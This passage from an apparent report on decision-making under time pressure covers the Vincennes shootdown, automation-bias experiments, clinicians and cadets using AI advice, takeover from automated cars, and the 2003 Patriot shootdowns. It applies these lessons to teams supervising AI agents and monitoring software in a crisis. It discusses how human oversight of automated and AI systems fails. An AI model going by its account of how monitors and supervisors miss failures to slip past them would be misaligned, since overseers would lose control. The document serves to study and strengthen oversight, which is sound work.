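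The pilots also faced a failure unrelated to their practice, in which the speed display gradually fell below the true speed. The group whose practice had been unpredictable took 118 seconds on average to identify it, and the other group took 136. This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups were more surprised than startled, as we would expect from a fault that develops silently.

The pilots had probably learned how uneven thrust affects an aircraft rather than a general skill at handling surprises. A team preparing for an AI crisis would therefore need to practice with a variety of faults that its own systems could plausibly develop. If it shut down the same system at an announced time every year, its training would be more like that of the group in which only two of ten pilots reached the runway.

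## How teams pass on information in the minutes before a decision

When the captain of Air France 447 came back to the cockpit, he had to rely on the instruments and what his two colleagues told him. The leader of a larger team depends even more on other people's reports, because one person can't watch every radar track on a ship or read every log during an incident.

A team can watch more things at once than one person can. Its members can also check each other's readings and share what they see until they have much the same situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Sharing and checking take time, as passing on the pilot's warning did in Baltimore.

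Cross-checking works only if people look separately. Suppose four operators each have a one in ten chance of misreading whether an aircraft is climbing. If they all read their own screens and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will be wrong one time in 10,000. If three of them repeat what the first one said, all four will be wrong one time in ten, and the person in charge will still hear four matching reports.

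On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had recorded its radar data and the buttons its operators pressed, so investigators could compare the crew's reports with what was on their screens. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy investigation, and comments from the senior officers who reviewed them.

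### How the airliner became an F-14

The *Vincennes* was already firing at Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. Iran had moved at least one F-14 there eight days earlier, and US commanders had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes.

| Time (GMT) | Airliner's distance in nautical miles and altitude, as recorded | What happened on the ship |
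|---|---|---|
| About 6:47 | 47 miles, 900 ft | The crew detected it and labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator reported a possible F-14 |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | An officer told the task force commander that it was an F-14 |
| 6:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | The captain held his fire |
| 6:53:45 | About 15 miles, 11,000 ft | Reports of a descent began at about this time |
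| 6:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 ft | The captain turned the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hit |

The first label came from a standing order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. The second came from a console setting. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The identification supervisor aimed his query at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it to everyone on an internal voice channel. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's tracking computer never recorded that code for the airliner.

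The label "F-14" spread within about two minutes. One operator typed it next to the aircraft's symbol on a large shared screen, and another passed it to other ships. The captain's air-defence adviser reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander, who agreed that the ship could fire but told it to warn the aircraft first. On the military distress channel, the crew addressed warnings to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then an "Iranian fighter", and then an "Iranian F-14". On the civilian distress channel, they kept addressing an "unknown aircraft".

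Several people also believed that the ship's signals intelligence team had reported an F-14. The team's operator denied it. Fogarty thought the team probably had made the report, while General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, was not convinced. Either way, people who thought they had heard two sources were more confident in the F-14 label than one reading on one console could justify.

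The crew did make some checks. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept track of aircraft in the area, queried the aircraft again and got only the type of code that civilian aircraft use, but the label stayed because Iranian military aircraft used that type too. Someone also looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the airliner's 27-minute delay in departing.

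At 6:51 an officer saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) to Captain Will Rogers and his adviser. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

Once the crew believed that the aircraft was an F-14, almost everything else they observed seemed to fit. The aircraft did not answer their warnings, as an attacker might not, but an airline pilot busy with take-off and air traffic control might not have been listening to the distress channel. It sent out no radar signals that the ship could detect, but F-14s can fly with their radar off. It was inside an airline corridor, but an attacker could hide there. None of these observations did much to distinguish a fighter from an airliner, so none should have made the crew much surer. Altitude was more informative, and Fogarty called it one of the most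 useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

A team facing an AI crisis could make the same mistake. If the first message calls an event a cyberattack, colleagues may assume that an intruder deleted missing logs to hide evidence, although a software fault could also delete them. A label is easier to challenge if the message also includes the observation behind it and names the person who made that observation.

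### The report of a descent

The captain received correct altitudes until about 6:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later the captain decided to fire. The airliner had been climbing all along. The radar data were accurate, and the coordinator's own screen would have shown the climb.

The coordinator said he used every gap on the voice channel to remind his superiors about the aircraft while they dealt with the gunboats. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The adviser did not check the screen in front of him before passing on the operators' report to the captain that the aircraft was descending. He said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but it is not clear that they reached this conclusion independently.

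Captain Rogers had also changed the adviser's job. For operations in the Gulf, he had moved this man, his best air-defence officer, to the seat beside him, so the ship's own air-warfare coordinator was an officer who had learned on the job. The adviser also had to report to the task force commander by radio. Crist thought this arrangement had removed a double check on the operators' reports. Fogarty thought it had left the adviser less able to assess the aircraft for himself.

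The equipment made checking harder. The large shared screens could not show altitude. Individual consoles gave it as a number, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The Navy had reserved the main voice channel for a few senior posts, but many other operators had joined it. It became so overloaded that the crew had to switch between two channels.

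Meanwhile, the captain was directing a gun battle. One of the ship's two guns jammed at 6:50, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks. He left the aircraft to his adviser. This let him concentrate on the battle, as intended, but he could then learn about the aircraft only through the adviser, who was relying on the operators.

### Did the errors decide the outcome?

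Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. He drew on the opinion of a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who used the term "scenario fulfillment" for what the coordinator seemed to have done, which was to unconsciously make the data fit his conviction that an F-14 was attacking. The coordinator also thought the air-warfare coordinator was a weak leader, so he took on more of a leading role himself.

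The timeline supports this explanation better for the descent reports than for the F-14 label. The label originated more than three minutes before the captain fired, from a console setting that a calm operator could also have forgotten to change. By the time of the descent reports, the crew had been in a gun battle for ten minutes and the aircraft was close. But Fogarty also suggested simpler explanations for those reports. The coordinator may have confused the distance and altitude figures, or called out only the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude. The two medical experts reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had ended, so their account is a plausible reconstruction, not a diagnosis.

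Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the crew had made mistakes but did not think those mistakes had decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the captain would still have had to treat the aircraft as an assumed enemy, because it had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship during a battle, and was not answering. The captain had less than five minutes to decide by Crowe's estimate, and about three minutes and 40 seconds by Fogarty's. Even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance. Crowe thought the report of a descent came too late to make a difference, and concluded that the captain had acted reasonably.

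At the press conference where Crowe presented the findings, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of a "sense of inexorability" about the events. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he also said the mistakes were neither critical nor due to negligence. He withdrew a letter of censure that one officer had received, and nobody was disciplined.

The timeline partly supports Crowe. At 20 miles the captain had both the F-14 label and permission to fire, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The label alone was not enough to make him shoot. But it did affect the task force commander, who could not check it and gave it as one of his reasons for agreeing.

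The effect of the reports of a descent is harder to judge, because they came just as the captain was running out of time. He wanted to stay outside the range of Iranian missiles, and his own missiles became less effective within about ten miles. He might have fired then regardless of what he heard. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Crowe admitted nobody could be certain how much the reports had mattered.

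Crowe's argument is weakest where he considers the errors one at a time. If none of them had occurred, the captain would have known that the unidentified aircraft was climbing inside an airline corridor and that one of his officers thought it was commercial. He might still have fired, but he would have had a much better reason to wait a few more seconds. Even if he acted reasonably on what he heard, his team may have served him poorly.

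### What critics of the investigation said

Dotterway (1992) argued in his Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, that stress had mattered less than a mix-up between two aircraft. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had reported the same aircraft as 4131, so the computer merged the two tracks and kept 4131, without alerting the operators. Another ship then gave 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. In interviews for the thesis, Rogers said that when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he had asked what 4474 was doing. He was told that it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

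The ship's recordings support part of this account. At 6:52 an operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, and the data showed an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, but the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit it.

Fogarty had ruled out a "track crossover", meaning two aircraft holding the same number at the same time. Dotterway described one number that referred to two aircraft in succession, so the two findings do not contradict each other. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, which was before or just as the reports of a descent began. So the A-6 could not have supplied the later readings, though it may have given someone the idea that the aircraft was descending.

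The thesis also has a weakness in its method. It separated the crew's recollections into those close to the radar data and those that were not, then found that the two groups looked like two different aircraft. Sorting the data this way would tend to produce two groups whatever the cause. Several crew members also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at or before the launch, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit.

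The mix-up over track numbers is still a plausible contributing cause, and Cox treats it as fact. A team responding to an AI crisis could make the same mistake if it refers to software agents by numbers that the system reuses. Asking about "the agent that is copying files" would take longer than giving a number, but it would reveal that the number had been reassigned.

Other critics questioned how the ship came to be in a battle. According to Cox, the *Vincennes* had crossed into Iranian territorial waters while pursuing gunboats that had fired near its helicopter. The public version of the investigation left this out. Crowe told reporters that the ship had been in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. Commanders of other ships in the area thought that Rogers had been too aggressive and had got himself into the situation. Film from on board shows confusion, cheering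 and shouting. If these critics are right, Rogers's own earlier choices, made when he had more time, created some of the time pressure that Crowe cited to defend him.

### Displays and training after the *Vincennes*

The Office of Naval Research began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme because of the *Vincennes* and the *Stark*, a US frigate that an Iraqi aircraft had attacked in 1987. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how the programme's researchers first studied experienced officers in simulated missions. The officers decided much as the fire commanders did. They mostly made sense of events by matching them to ones they had seen before, and built a new explanation in only 12 per cent of the exchanges that the researchers analysed. When they chose an action, they recognised a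 suitable tactic 94 per cent of the time.

The officers made errors like those on the *Vincennes*. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. They sometimes attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. These errors occurred in simulations, which suggests that crowded screens and limited memory can cause them even without the fear of being killed.

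The researchers designed a new display to reduce the load on memory while leaving the decision to the officer. It had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a plot of its past altitude and distance. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, what was unknown, and what the officer had to assume. For example, an officer who thought an aircraft was a threat might see that this judgment depended on assuming that it was carrying a weapon.

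Eight expert teams then tried an early version in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. With the display, the teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the display 66 per cent of the time.

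These results are encouraging, particularly because the teams noticed more while talking less. But eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers could not tell which parts of the display had helped. The teams also took more defensive action against real threats, but this does not prove that a crew would be less likely to shoot down an airliner. The officers disliked a panel that showed how closely an aircraft matched the typical features of known threats, and the researchers dropped it from the next version.

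TADMUS also developed training, which Johnston, Paris and Smith describe in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. It consists of a half-hour workshop on teamwork followed by practice in a simulator, and teaches team members to exchange information, communicate clearly, support each other and take the initiative. After the first practice run, an instructor leads a review in which the team identifies its own good and poor teamwork. The officer playing the captain leads the review after the second run, and each member has to recall specific examples. The team can replay the scenario and pause it at important moments. Team members also see what was on the captain's display, so they learn which information the captain needs to hear from them.

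Earlier experiments, mostly with teams of three to five people, had found that TADMUS training improved performance under stress. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, reports the same for several of the training methods. By June 1999, Johnston and colleagues had begun to test the display and the training together. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Only four teams had finished by then, too few to show whether the combination was better than either part alone.

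Armed forces still hit aircraft from friendly countries. In March 2026 Kuwaiti fire brought down three US F-15E fighters.

### Speaking up to someone who seems to know better

Before the *Vincennes* sailed to the Gulf, airlines had begun to train crews to challenge their captains. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The two other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him land, and ten people died. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which teaches junior members to state concerns clearly and captains to ask for them.

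In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training in aviation. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed how they behaved, but the reviewers could not establish that it made flying safer. Airline accidents are so rare that even a real improvement would be hard to detect.

The captain of the *Vincennes* heard the officer call out "possible COMAIR". But as the investigators recorded it, the officer gave his conclusion without the evidence for it. "It's climbing through 8,000 feet" would have taken no longer to say, and the captain could have compared it with the reports of a descent that he heard two minutes later. The captain could also have asked the officer why he thought the plane might be a commercial aircraft.

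The crew of the *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, had better information than they passed on. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, two crew members recalled telling the officer in charge of the control room that the aircraft was a regular Iranian passenger flight, but the officer did not recall hearing this. Another remembered people yelling about a commercial aircraft. The ship's captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat to his ship and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

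Cox writes that Carlson had concluded the aircraft was an airliner but kept this to himself, because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the *Vincennes* gave its crew better information. That radar actually could not show its operators an aircraft's type or even its size. Carlson's ship had also just come under Rogers's tactical command, which may have made it harder for Carlson to contradict him.

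People outside an AI company could be in Carlson's position. A customer or a smaller laboratory might see signs that the company has misunderstood what its system is doing, but say nothing because the company has more complete logs. The company's incident team could avoid this by asking outsiders what they see before telling them what the team thinks has happened.

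## How people use machine advice and take over from automatic systems

The computers on the *Vincennes* had the airliner's altitude right, but the captain relied on what his crew told him and shot it down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the shootdown as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. Its claim that the system had identified a civilian airliner goes too far, because the ship's radar could not show an aircraft's type. People also make the opposite mistake of relying on a machine that is wrong.

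A machine may advise while a person decides, as when a program marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray and a doctor chooses the treatment. Or the machine may act while a person watches and can intervene, which is called supervisory control. A team in an AI crisis would probably face both at once. A monitoring program might flag the important alerts for the team while AI agents kept acting.

### Errors of omission and commission

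Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. If a monitoring program fails to detect a stolen password, for example, the security team may overlook the odd logins too. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. The team might shut down a harmless program because the monitor flagged it, without opening the logs that would have shown it was harmless.

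The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They had to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge moved into its red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds. There were 100 such events.

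Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
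| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed about 40 per cent. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or gauges would have shown the mistake. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

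They did this even though they did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it had announced about 81 per cent of events, when it had actually announced 94 per cent. Evidently, people can doubt a machine when asked about it and still not check it when they are busy. An emergency team may therefore be relying completely on its monitoring software even if all its members say they don't fully trust it.

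The aid still raised the students' total score. Students using it got fewer than six of the 12 events where it failed right, while unaided students got nearly all of them right. The aid more than made up for this on the other 88 events. If people's behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped improving the total once it failed on about one event in five. But the total counts every event equally, and in an emergency the rare event that a machine gets wrong may matter more than all the routine ones. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about cockpit design, though the participants were students who had done two practice runs.

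### Why experienced people stop checking

Professionals make the same errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained the errors by how people divide their attention. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automatic system that has usually worked. It appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automatic one for attention. A student struggling to keep a symbol on its target checks the gauges less often because the aid seems to be monitoring them.

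Lack of attention can also explain errors of commission. Some people act on the advice without looking at anything else. Others look at the instrument but trust the machine more. A person may also look straight at the contradicting reading and not take it in, so making operators open the right screen doesn't ensure that they check the advice.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts and novices both become complacent, and simple practice doesn't cure it. This makes sense if the machine is nearly always right, because someone who checks a system that errs once in 1,000 cases will find nothing wrong the other 999 times and learn from practice that checking is a waste of effort. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make its human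 supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures.

Checking a reliable machine less can be reasonable, because people have limited attention and can use it for something else. It is a mistake when one missed failure would be worse than the effort of doing all the checks, which is often the case in systems that can cause a disaster.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. An earlier experiment suggests they overstated the point about training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and gave some participants training about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

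The two errors may differ because advice prompts a trained person to check it, while nothing prompts a check when the system is silent. If so, teams need to run checks at fixed times, even when no alarm has sounded. Adding a colleague won't help much if both people are waiting for the same alarm.

### AI advice against the clock

Recent experiments have tested how experts use AI advice under real deadlines. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images with an AI model's predictions beside them. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

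The researchers used a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. They counted a case of automation bias when a specialist had been on the right side of the threshold alone but moved to the wrong side with the AI, whose prediction was also wrong. They measured reliance with this formula:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

A specialist who first estimated 20 per cent, saw a prediction of 40 and settled on 30 would have a reliance of 0.5. Ignoring the prediction gives 0 and adopting it gives 1.

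| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of estimates, with or without the countdown. But the specialists relied on the advice more when they were short of time, by an amount that would rarely arise by chance. More experienced specialists relied on it less.

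The finding that errors were larger under time pressure is less certain. It is based on only 19 cases in each condition, the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically, so it could be due to chance.

The 7 per cent is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But some of the 38 cases may be ordinary inconsistency of the kind Goldberg found in clinicians. Doctors who judge the same image two weeks apart sometimes disagree with themselves, and no group repeated the task without AI. The AI also moved 29 estimates from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one, so it did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, although it reduced the average error.

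#### Whichever answer came first

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on machines and another in which it made them rely less. Some of the disagreement may come from whether people see the machine's advice before or after they make their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw an AI's prediction at the start of each task. Those with more time moved further away from predictions that were wrong. In another experiment, participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, and those with more time were more willing to change their minds and accept it. In both experiments, hurried people stuck more closely to the answer that came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

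The pathologists saw the prediction together with the image, so their greater reliance on it when rushed fits this pattern. Hou and colleagues likewise report that people rely more on an AI's suggestions when they have had little time to look at the situation beforehand, and follow them less blindly when they have enough time afterwards.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested what happens when advice comes after the other information. They gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. For each case, the clinician heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to decide which treatments the child needed, such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In six of the cases, a display listed the findings as they came in and added recommendations at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

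The clinicians got about 55 per cent of decisions right without the display and about two thirds right with the recommendations. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high. A display that listed the findings but gave no recommendation had no clear effect.

Wrong advice did little harm. Of 102 wrong recommendations, only two were followed by a switch to a wrong answer, and six by a wrong first answer. One reason is that in a third of the decisions with recommendations, the clinicians had moved on to the next case before the advice appeared. Correct advice often went unused for the same reason. When a correct recommendation appeared after a clinician had chosen a wrong answer, the clinician kept the wrong answer in 51 cases and switched to the right one in 15.

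An AI system that takes two minutes to analyse an incident may have little influence on a team that has already made up its mind, even if the analysis is good. A provisional explanation shown immediately may influence the team too much.

#### Cadets and puzzle solvers

Armed forces already use AI to choose targets faster. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used a system called Maven to get in minutes information that used to take hours or days. To see how future officers handle advice from AI, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed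 was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. But only about half the advice was wrong. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' lower rate, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment may not fully remove this difference in skill. The public also took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots were common, whereas the cadets took it in 2025.

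According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This may overstate their distrust of machines, because the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If it didn't include them, it would mean the cadets rejected nearly 90 per cent of the correct advice, which appeared in only about half of the trials counted. Ignoring the advice would also have been reasonable, since it was right no more than half the time. The experiment is better evidence of how often people follow bad advice than of how often they reject good advice. It had no trials without a deadline, so it can't show what time pressure added.

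People solving unfamiliar puzzles followed wrong advice much more often. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, with an AI assistant they could consult. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant made them more confident, even when it had misled them. A time limit changed the scores, but the pattern remained. It also remained when participants were both paid for correct answers and given feedback.

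These participants often had no good answer of their own, while the trauma clinicians usually had one before the advice appeared. People who do have an answer may be more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions together with an AI missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from it, and it misled them on 1.7 per cent of the occasions when it could have. In an AI crisis, even experienced engineers could be in the same position as the puzzle solvers. If nobody on the team recognises what is happening, a monitoring program's confident explanation may be the only one they have.

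### Explanations, forced pauses and deciding first

Having the machine explain its advice can help people see when it is wrong, but only under certain conditions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. In other research, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested adding a language model's written analysis to an AI's advice, presented either all at once or in steps. Neither version significantly changed how accurate people were or how much they relied on the AI.

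The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took a little extra work. An incident team would therefore probably gain more from a link to the exact log entry behind an alert than from a paragraph about why the alert is credible. The arrow that showed naval officers whether an aircraft was climbing made checking easy in the same way.

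A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, such as a compulsory pause or a rule that people must record their own answer before they see the machine's. In tasks with a single decision, these steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But three of them failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and they did least for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Operators may look for ways around a safeguard that annoys them.

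Mastrianni and colleagues report that deciding first can also make people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether these are right or wrong. Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree 100 times, and the machine is right in 75 of those cases. If deciding first makes the doctor reject the machine's answer 20 more times, regardless of who is right, the doctor avoids five errors and makes 15 new ones. With this effect, the rule helps only if the machine is wrong in most of the disagreements. It would work better if it made people look again at the evidence, as it did for one emergency physician in the trauma experiment, who said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong because it forced a moment of thought.

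People may not have time to decide before seeing the machine's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues also describe an experiment on choosing medication in which participants under time pressure were faster when the AI's advice came first than when they had to decide first, and about equally accurate. The participants were not medical experts. If the same is true of experts, deciding first suits decisions that take minutes. For a response needed within seconds, a team would have to agree beforehand which kinds of machine advice it will act on without checking.

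### Taking over from a machine that acts

Under supervisory control, a person may have nothing to do for hours and then have to correct a machine within seconds. People who monitor an automatic system notice its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Hou and colleagues explain that passive monitoring lets attention drift, so people take in less of what is in front of them.

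The drift weakens every part of situation awareness. The supervisor sees less of what is happening. If the machine's workings are hidden, the supervisor may also not know its current goal or which of its assumptions no longer hold. Someone who has only followed step-by-step recommendations will struggle to predict what comes next. The supervisor has to rebuild all of this awareness before choosing a sensible action, so recovery takes much longer than reaching for a control.

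On Air France 447, the co-pilot took the controls at once, but the crew never recognised the stall. They were surprised and stressed, and they had to work out what the aircraft was doing after the autopilot had flown it for hours.

In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in which a driver had to take control back from an automated car. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 75 metres. The averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, and were quicker if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

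These takeover times end when the driver starts to steer or brake, or otherwise takes control, so they don't show whether the driver has understood the situation. In a 2014 simulator experiment, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering was stable. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about a kilometre in that time.

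Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers to take over either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally took over less well. The same trade-off between speed and accuracy appears when people judge moving dots or play chess.

Some people take much longer than average to take over. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over with no emergency and no deadline, their times ranged from about two seconds to about 26. An alarm that leaves five seconds may be enough for most drivers but too short for others. Designers who rely on a person as the last safeguard have to assume how quickly that person will respond, and a wrong assumption can be fatal, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX.

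Most of these experiments took place in simulators, with participants who had stopped driving only minutes earlier and knew that something would happen. Real drivers may be slower after months of trouble-free automation. The times are probably also much too short for an AI crisis. A driver can look up and see the road, but someone taking over from a group of software agents has to read logs to find out what they have done, and the agents may still be acting in the meantime.

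### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F-18, killing the three airmen aboard. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) counts these as two of only 11 Patriot engagements. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to study what had gone wrong.

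In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching would have been a target. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar signals, and its software handled unusual cases badly. Crews were at first told not to use the automatic mode, but they began using it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and it worked well enough that the Army came to trust it.

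Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew was allowed to fire in self-defence. Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the units to be prepared, but they were in automatic mode with a target already on the system, so making a launcher ready was the same as ordering it to fire. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The launched missile flew towards where the false track had been, used its own seeker to look for a target, and found the F-18.

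The safeguard gave people time to think, but it also changed what a familiar order meant. The crew probably never knew the F-18 was there, so nobody misjudged it. The error was about what the machine would do next, which supervisors lose track of more easily than any other part of situation awareness. A pause in an AI system could cause the same error if the operators don't know which actions will run when the pause ends.

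An Army board thought the officer could have stopped the engagement after the launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley disagreed. He thought the board was judging with hindsight, and that the crews had done what their training and their commanders had taught them. The Army had told crews to trust the system without question, and after 1991 it had cut their training and the experience required. Training consisted mainly of rote drills. Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. That gives him a stake in the argument, but a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

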